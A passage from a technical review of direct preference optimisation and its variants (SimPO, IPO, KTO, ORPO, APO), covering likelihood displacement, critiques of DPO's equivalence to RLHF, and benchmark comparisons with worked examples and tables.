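| Implicit reward of the chosen answer | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected answer | 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Margin between the implicit rewards | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

In outcome A, the desired result, the chosen answer has become about 148 times as likely, the rejected one has become much less likely, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127.

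In outcome B, the chosen answer has become 148 times *less* likely. The rejected answer has become less likely by an even larger factor, so the margin and the DPO loss are the same as in outcome A.

The exact text of a long answer is so improbable in either case (*e*^−120 is about 10^−52) that no user would ever have seen it. The fall matters because the same parameter changes also lower the probability of thousands of similar answers, and that probability must shift to other answers.

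### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement*, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance if they mean the opposite.

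Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on the number of training examples, or on answers with many tokens. Razin and colleagues therefore tested it with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one pair and averaged the largest drop in the chosen token's probability over ten prompts:

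| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

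The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because the model's output still means yes. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

The cause lies in how a model represents tokens. Its last layer holds one vector for each token, and a token's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel out, and the difference may have little to do with the chosen token.

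In a one-dimensional toy example, "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is 1 − 2 = −1, towards "Yes". A step of size 1 changes the score of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended. But if the model started with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", the step lowers "No" to 0.53 and raises "Yes" to 0.46.

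For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let *H⁺* be the sum of the model's internal states across the chosen answer and *H⁻* the same for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen answers gained probability after training on low-scoring pairs and lost it after training on high-scoring pairs, with consistently larger losses at higher scores. The number of characters the two answers shared, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor of these losses.

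Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training makes an answer less likely. Suppose that at some position in the rejected answer, the model gives the answer's actual token a probability of 0.01 and three other tokens 0.60, 0.20 and 0.19. A gradient step against the 0.01 token raises the scores of the other three in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, their probabilities become about 0.70, 0.16 and 0.15, so only the most likely token gains. Because similar contexts share parameters, tokens that the chosen answer needs can also lose probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this pattern on Pythia-410M, a small model, where both answers lost probability while the model's most confident outputs gained it.

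*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a further, purely arithmetical reason. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. If the earlier SFT stage taught the model to reproduce the chosen answers, those answers are roughly samples from the reference model, and any change to the model makes them less likely on average. Razin and colleagues' low-scoring pairs gained probability, however, so displacement is not inevitable, although some have concluded that it is.

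The fall in the probability of chosen answers may do little harm in ordinary chat training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for four epochs and tracked ten chosen answers. Under DPO, all ten steadily became less probable. A variant called SquaredPO largely prevented severe falls, but on benchmarks it was slightly better than DPO at coding, worse at science subjects and otherwise about equal.

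Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to teach two instruct models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, so most pairs ranked one refusal above another, much like "No" over "Never". A careful developer would discard such pairs, but anyone who samples pairs from a model that already refuses most unsafe requests will get many of them.

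### Adding an SFT term

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for keeping the chosen answer likely, by adding the SFT loss on that answer with a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

With this loss, outcome A in the worked example beats outcome B. Choosing λ is a trade-off, because a large λ turns the procedure back into imitation.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the SFT term on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They did not go higher because at 0.5 the SFT term was already about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the uncorrected win rate stayed at 21.9%. This small gain is probably overstated,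 since they chose the weight by its score on the same test.

A weight of 0.03 is also very weak. For the two terms to be of similar size at 0.5, the SFT loss must be an average per token. If the chosen answer in the worked example has 100 tokens, the loss for outcome B is then only 0.003 higher than for outcome A. Such a term can decide between otherwise equal outcomes but would not offset a strong push in the other direction.

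In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores worked better and raised refusal rates well above where they started. This favours filtering the data over changing the loss, at least when the problem comes from pairs of near-identical answers.

A model can get worse at other tasks even when the chosen answers keep their probability. Ye Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using a per-token version of DPO with an SFT term of weight 0.5. The chosen answers kept roughly their original probability, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. The model's accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but its accuracy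 fell by 30 points on a task that the preference data did not include, in which it had to reply with one of five fixed labels. The experiment had no run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether the term made this drop larger or smaller.

### The claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms. The derivation supports this under three assumptions, all of which critics have challenged: people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover the answers that matter, and training reaches the optimum.

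### Preferences that do not fit Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry gives each answer one score, so preferences can't form a cycle. A group's preferences can, even when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match a two-thirds majority, the winner's score must be 0.69 higher than the loser's, so over the full cycle A would have to score 2.08 more than itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses such a case to argue for learning preferences directly, without assuming an underlying score. If a model were trained with DPO on all three comparisons equally, the best fit would be equal scores, and the model would learn nothing from the comparisons.

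Disagreement between annotators causes problems even when the preferences contain no cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal which kinds of annotator a dataset contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

Replacing people with a language model may not solve the problem. Bradley–Terry implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C should be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' choices meet this condition, and all the models tested violated it by more than sampling noise could explain. At least some of the choices were moral dilemmas, though, so this is only indirect evidence about models that grade answers.

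However, RLHF normally also assumes Bradley–Terry when it trains the reward model, so a failure of that assumption is a reason to doubt both RLHF and DPO and does not favour either.

They do differ when judges *always* prefer one answer. Bradley–Terry then implies an infinite gap in reward, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin forever, whatever the value of β, so the constraint towards the reference model stops working. This argument comes from the work that introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), a DPO variant. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts it and adds that IPO has a related weakness, since it keeps the *ratio* of the two answers' probabilities near the reference ratio but the individual probabilities can still drift.

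This case is common because most datasets contain one judgement per pair, which makes every observed preference unanimous. The training objective for a reward model also favours widening gaps without limit, but in practice training stops with finite scores, which PPO then optimises under a KL penalty. DPO has no second stage in which β can restrain the model, so developers rely on stopping early.

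### Answers that the data do not cover

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave the best-known counterexample. There are three possible answers and one comparison, in which the first beats the second:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

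If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of the first two answers, the DPO loss is log(1 + (*b*/*a*)^β). It is at its minimum when *b* is 0, no matter how the other two answers share the probability, as in the earlier example with 0.2, 0 and 0.8. In this case, though, the reference model would never give answer 3, and the optimum of PPO's objective leaves such answers at zero. Xu and colleagues generalised this result, proving that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that does.

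The example is weaker than it looks because real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and the reward model was not trained on comparisons involving answer 3 either, so it could overrate that answer. If the reference model gave answer 3 a probability of 0.001 and β were 0.1, overrating it by 0.84 relative to answer 1 would be enough to make answer 3 nine times as likely as answer 1 under the optimal RLHF policy. The KL penalty makes such a mistake less damaging but does not rule it out.

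The example shows what the loss permits, which differs from what training produces. If the three scores could move independently, a DPO step would raise the first, lower the second and leave the third alone, and the model would move towards answer 1. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so a step can also change the third score. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible answers each, using only some of the comparisons. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their PPO run kept the probability of such answers low, because PPO samples them during training and applies the penalty to them. The refusal experiment shows the same failure in a full-size model.

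DPO's theoretical guarantees require data that cover every answer any candidate policy might produce, according to Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their alternative trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which the models agree. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, though the proof applies to a simplified setting in which each answer's probability can change independently.

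### An optimum that training may not reach

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, which no real network can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can matter even when the preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly and the data cover every answer.

Their example has three equally likely answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter θ. Raising θ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. To match them, DPO has to raise θ, since answer 1 should beat answer 3. With β at 1, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Answer 2, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.85. RLHF with the true rewards would lower θ to make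 answer 2 more likely, because it maximises the average reward over the answers the model gives.

Real models have far more than one parameter, but even billions are few compared with the number of possible prompts and answers, so some version of the problem must exist in practice. The example also shows that the mix of comparisons in the dataset can change the result, even if each label is correct. The fairest defence of DPO is that RLHF doesn't have the true rewards either, only a reward model of limited capacity fitted to the same lopsided data.

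Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the equivalence breaks down if the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly, because DPO can then lower its loss while still ranking the pair incorrectly. In the earlier worked example, the reference gap is −10. If the true reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy moves the gap by 0.5/0.1 = 5, to −5, which leaves the rejected answer 148 times likelier than the chosen one.

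But that is also the optimum of the RLHF objective, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The equation that links rewards to policies holds whichever answer the policy ranks first, so their argument looks more like an objection to the shared objective than to the equivalence of the two methods. The objection is still fair, because people who label an answer as better presumably want the model to give it more often than the worse one, and neither method guarantees that.

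Yuan and colleagues add a point about training speed. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the model improves *relative to the reference*, so the pressure may fade before the model has the order right. They call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference gap is −3 and the model has reached −1. The weight is down to 0.12 although the ranking is still wrong. With the much smaller values of β that developers normally use, the effect is milder: in the worked pair, the weight is still 0.27 when the model reaches a tie. The situation itself is common, however. On UltraFeedback, even a Llama model that had already been through preference tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. (These are total log-probabilities, so length accounts for some of it.)

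Perhaps the most practical objection is that nobody trains DPO to its optimum, and with unanimous labels nobody would want to. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the policies with the lowest DPO loss can include some that give almost no probability to any of the chosen answers in the training set. Stopping early avoids this, but the right moment to stop for pairs of similar answers is too soon for pairs of very different ones. PPO runs also end far from their optimum, as InstructGPT's settings implied. Two methods with the same optimum can produce very different policies before they reach it, so a developer can't use the equivalence to predict which one will give the better model after a day of training.

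### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The results are now dated, but their baselines included both the SFT checkpoint and a model trained only on the chosen answers, which many later papers left out.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2-large. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs, so the team knew the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It beat PPO even when PPO had access to the classifier. Since both methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO optimised it less well in these runs.

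The second was summarising Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. DPO, PPO and the chosen-only control all started from the same SFT checkpoint of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both results are at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The chosen-only model did not improve significantly on the SFT checkpoint.

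That last result is early evidence that the rejected answers contribute something. But it may have a simpler explanation, because the chosen summaries came from a model much like the SFT checkpoint, and imitating them could hardly have taught it much. The experiment does show that DPO could improve the model using answers that were barely worth imitating.

Human volunteers also compared summaries from several models with those from the best PPO model, preferring DPO's 58% of the time and the SFT checkpoint's 43% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% of the time when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. The team used the second prompt for its main results because its results agreed better with human judgments. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written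 ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

The third task was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from Anthropic and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. No SFT checkpoint existed, so the team fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen answers and ran DPO from the resulting model. Comparing this chosen-only model with the DPO model is therefore a before-and-after comparison. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers from the chosen-only model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

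The dialogue test included little direct comparison with PPO. The one public PPO model the team tried did no better than untuned Pythia, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO. Xu and colleagues later tuned PPO carefully and got better results from it than from DPO.

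## SimPO and other variants: how much the choice of loss matters

By the end of 2024, researchers had proposed at least twenty variants of DPO's loss, usually reporting that the new loss beat DPO's. If the new losses are better, the gains measured with DPO understate what training on comparisons can add to imitation. If the reported improvements come from something else, such as more careful tuning, developers can choose a loss mostly for convenience. This section starts with SimPO because Meng and colleagues tested it against DPO and seven other losses.

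### SimPO's score and margin

A model generates answers using only its own probabilities, but DPO's implicit reward scores them relative to the reference model. A pair can therefore have a low DPO loss while the rejected answer is still the more likely one. Meng and colleagues found that, on UltraFeedback after DPO training, the rejected answer still had a higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

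SimPO uses that average as the score, so it needs no reference model. It also subtracts a margin γ, so the chosen answer has to lead by a set amount before the pressure eases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The match with generation is loose. Some search procedures rank whole answers by their average log-probability, but a chat model normally samples one token at a time and never computes the average.

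Suppose the chosen answer has 150 tokens and a log-probability of −120, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −110. The rejected answer has the higher total only because it is shorter. SimPO uses the per-token averages, −0.8 and −1.1, which rank the chosen answer first. Multiplying by a β of 2 gives scores of −1.6 and −2.2, so the chosen answer leads by 0.6. Subtracting a margin γ of 1 leaves −0.4, for a loss of about 0.91, compared with 0.44 without the margin. The margin also raises the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.35 to 0.60, so training keeps widening the gap between two answers that the model already ranks correctly.

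DPO also has an implicit margin, as both Meng and colleagues and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) point out. Its loss depends on the difference between the trained model's scores for the two answers, minus the same difference under the reference model, which acts as the margin. If the reference model's log-probabilities are −120 for the preferred answer and −110 for the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the margin is −1, so the loss allows the rejected answer some lead. SimPO applies the same positive margin to every pair, regardless of how the starting model scored the two answers.

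SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied training data, and they found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They warn that a model could still, in principle, reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

SimPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. With the token counts above, its loss in the worked DPO example is 0.71 for outcome A, where the chosen answer gained probability, and 0.68 for outcome B, where it lost probability. The loss slightly favours B because a fall in log-probability counts for more when the answer is shorter. Meng and colleagues also found that increasing the margin γ lowered the average log-probability of chosen answers. As γ grew, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then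 fell.

### Which change does the work

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's two changes one at a time, and later added each of them to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B:

| | Base setting (%) | Instruct setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with averaging per token | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |
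| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without averaging per token | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Averaging is the more important change. Without it, SimPO produced long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. In the Base setting, adding averaging to DPO, which keeps the reference model, gave it nearly all of SimPO's advantage, so SimPO's higher scores probably didn't come from dropping that model.

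In the Instruct column, however, averaging made DPO five points worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the stored pairs, which had a strong length bias in the Base setting, while the chosen and rejected answers in the Instruct setting were of similar length. The Tülu 3 team has since recommended length-averaged DPO, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows that advice, mostly with β at 5. Averages are much smaller than sums, so they need a larger β, and values of β can't be compared across losses.

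SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation that runs the reference model during training.

### SimPO's results in 2024

The main experiments covered two model families, each in the Base and Instruct settings. Every cell gives the score of the starting model, then DPO, then SimPO:

| | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
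|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 | 4.8 / 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 | 5.2 / 6.5 / 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 | 6.2 / 6.3 / 6.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 | 6.9 / 7.0 / 7.0 |

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points. In each of the four settings, DPO's gain over the starting model was larger, ranging from 6.7 to 14.3 points. Only the Base settings measure a gain over pure imitation, since the released Instruct models may already have had preference tuning. MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, shows little difference between DPO and SimPO.

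In the Instruct settings, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a small ranking model called PairRM picked the best and worst. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, DPO's score for Llama rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. That gain of 7.9 points is larger than SimPO's original 4.4-point lead over DPO, so better labels mattered more than a better loss. SimPO rose to 53.7%, partly through new values for β and γ, but without the length correction SimPO and DPO both scored 47.5%. The scores of most of the losses also moved closer together with the new labels.

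The appendix covers maths and knowledge, again with the starting model, DPO and SimPO in that order:

| | GSM8K, school maths (%) | MMLU, knowledge (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 58.5 / 59.2 | 40.4 / 53.1 / 50.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 | 64.9 / 64.3 / 64.0 | 45.3 / 53.5 / 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 | 60.4 / 60.5 / 60.5 | 66.8 / 66.7 / 68.4 |
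| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 | 67.1 / 66.9 / 65.6 | 51.7 / 59.0 / 60.7 |

SimPO lowered the maths score in every setting, by as much as 18 points. Knowledge barely changed, and truthfulness scores mostly rose.

After users complained about lost skills in the released Llama models, Meng and colleagues traced much of the damage to the learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, SimPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but the model's score on another version of the maths test fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At half that rate, it scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.0% on the maths test. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for DPO, and left the maths score about the same.

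### IPO, KTO, ORPO and APO

**IPO** counters the endless widening of the gap under unanimous labels by replacing DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that has a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With τ at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. Both outcomes in the worked DPO example have a gap of 20, which gives an IPO loss of 225, compared with 25 at the start of training. Because the IPO loss rises once the gap passes 5, training with it would have pushed the gap back toward 5 well before it reached 20.

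**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only single answers marked good or bad, such as a thumbs-up button might supply, rather than pairs. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives its loss as 1 − σ(*r̂* − *z*) for a good answer and 1 − σ(*z* − *r̂*) for a bad one. Here *r̂* is DPO's implicit reward and *z* is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so KTO compares each answer's reward with the model's average drift. The method is named after the psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and developers can weight good and bad answers differently. The loss curve is flat at both ends. If a good answer's reward is 5 below *z*, its gradient weight is only about 0.007, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.99. The examples that the model gets most wrong therefore have little effect on KTO training,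 which helps if they are mislabelled but hurts if they are just difficult.

**ORPO**, odds ratio preference optimisation, merges SFT and preference tuning into one stage with no reference model. If *p* is the exponential of an answer's average log-probability, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{1-p(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{1-p(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

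The first term is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answer, averaged per token. The second compares the odds of the two answers. In the SimPO example, *p* is 0.45 for the chosen answer and 0.33 for the rejected one, so the terms are 0.80 and 0.48λ. The imitation term probably explains why ORPO often preserved maths skills in Meng and colleagues' tests. Starting from the Llama Base model, ORPO raised the GSM8K score from 46.3% to 50.0%, but it scored only 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2.

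**APO**, anchored preference optimisation, targets likelihood displacement. Its APO-Zero version scores each answer separately against the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

APO-Zero's loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and when the rejected one becomes less likely. In the DPO example, the loss is −0.44 for outcome A and −0.30 for outcome B, so unlike DPO and SimPO, APO-Zero gives a clearly lower loss to the outcome in which the chosen answer becomes more likely. Raising the probability of the chosen answers makes sense when they are better than what the model would write, but not when they are worse.

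### What happens when every loss gets a fair trial

The best loss depends on the test. In Meng and colleagues' tables, IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, and they note that many variants show no advantage over standard DPO. Saeidi and colleagues, using nearly the same Mistral model and preference data, recommend KTO, partly for its maths results. Meng and colleagues' results partly agree, since KTO scored 38.5% on maths in their Mistral Base setting, against 21.8% for DPO.

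SimPO's lead may be partly due to more extensive tuning. Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every loss, but twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO, the smallest of which was 0.01.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran much wider searches, which took about 651 GPU-days. For DPO, the best β was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both outside the range that Meng and colleagues had searched. All losses started from the same SFT checkpoint, and ORPO ran without its imitation term. The results for Llama, and for Qwen2.5-7B on six maths tests, were:

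| | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Maths average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 |

SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 0.8 points, about the size of the measurement error. SimPO was at a disadvantage this time because only one learning rate was tried for it on Llama, compared with three for DPO, so it might have done slightly better with a full search. All of these losses improved on the SFT checkpoint by far more than they differed from each other.

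The one consistent difference was between pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), which depend on the gap between two answers' scores, and pointwise losses such as APO-Zero, which adjust each answer's score separately. Pairwise losses did better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, in maths, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two kinds were about equal at 3 billion parameters and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific biases that raise or lower both answers' scores together, which pairwise losses cancel and pointwise losses don't.

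The best settings help explain why the pairwise losses are so similar. IPO did best on Llama with a parameter of 0.001, which sets its target gap at 500. A model is unlikely to get near that in one pass through the data, so the target, which is what distinguishes IPO, has little effect. With β at 0.003, DPO's weight on a pair is still 0.43 after the gap has grown by 100. Both losses therefore push chosen answers up and rejected ones down with nearly constant force. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, losses that use the same kind of score push the model in the same direction.

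They also tested ORPO's main selling point, which is that it needs only one training stage. Trained that way from the base model, ORPO reached 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With a separate SFT stage first and the imitation term removed, it reached 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4% in the same experiment. A tenth of the SFT examples, about 21,000, gave nearly the full benefit.

Giving every loss the same settings isn't fair either. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on school maths problems. No variant beat DPO's 49.8% by a statistically significant amount. ORPO came closest to doing so, with 53.9%, and SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.2%. But Li set β to 0.1 and SimPO's γ to 0.5, so the average token of the chosen answer had to be about 150 times as likely as that of the rejected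 one to clear SimPO's margin. Under Meng and colleagues' main settings, the factor is between about 1.1 and 2.2. Li's result is therefore weak evidence of how SimPO performs when properly tuned. In Li's runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, partly because it produced better-formatted answers.

SimPO is now the baseline for newer losses. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removes β and γ and trains on the difference between the two responses' values of *p*, the quantity used in ORPO. It reports gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the best earlier methods. Liao and colleagues set a separate margin for each pair, and *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the margin as a ratio. Both report better results than SimPO. Given what happened to SimPO's lead over DPO in independent tests, these claims need independent tests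 too.

Fan and colleagues have more convincing evidence that SimPO is hard to tune. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs with similar scores, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with very different scores, and with a larger β, the same change made almost no difference. DPO is also hard to tune. In Liao and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, some values of β made the model score lower than its SFT checkpoint on MT-Bench.

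### How much the settings matter within DPO

The most thorough study of DPO's settings is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on data released for Olmo 3. For each size, they varied the learning rate and β and scored the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. Training and evaluation took almost 12,000 GPU-hours, including some runs on Llama models.

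On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model would win about 84% of comparisons between the two. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint, a win rate of about 73%, while the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint. The choice of settings can therefore change the rating by more than the whole preference-tuning stage adds. Each combination had only one training run, so part of the spread may be chance.

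Choosing the settings with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor shortcut. On a scale from 0 (the best combination tried) to 1 (the worst), the settings chosen this way averaged 0.62 for chat and 0.50 for the other tests. This is partly because the loss depends on β, so values from runs with different β are not directly comparable. Stopping runs early was a better shortcut. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size.

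No single setting was best on every metric. The four chat benchmarks ranked the settings similarly, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, and the two judge models agreed closely except on the smallest Qwen model. The seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following correlated weakly or not at all with one another, with averages between −0.10 and 0.27. This is partly to be expected, since they measure different skills. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for those seven tests was five times the best one for chat.

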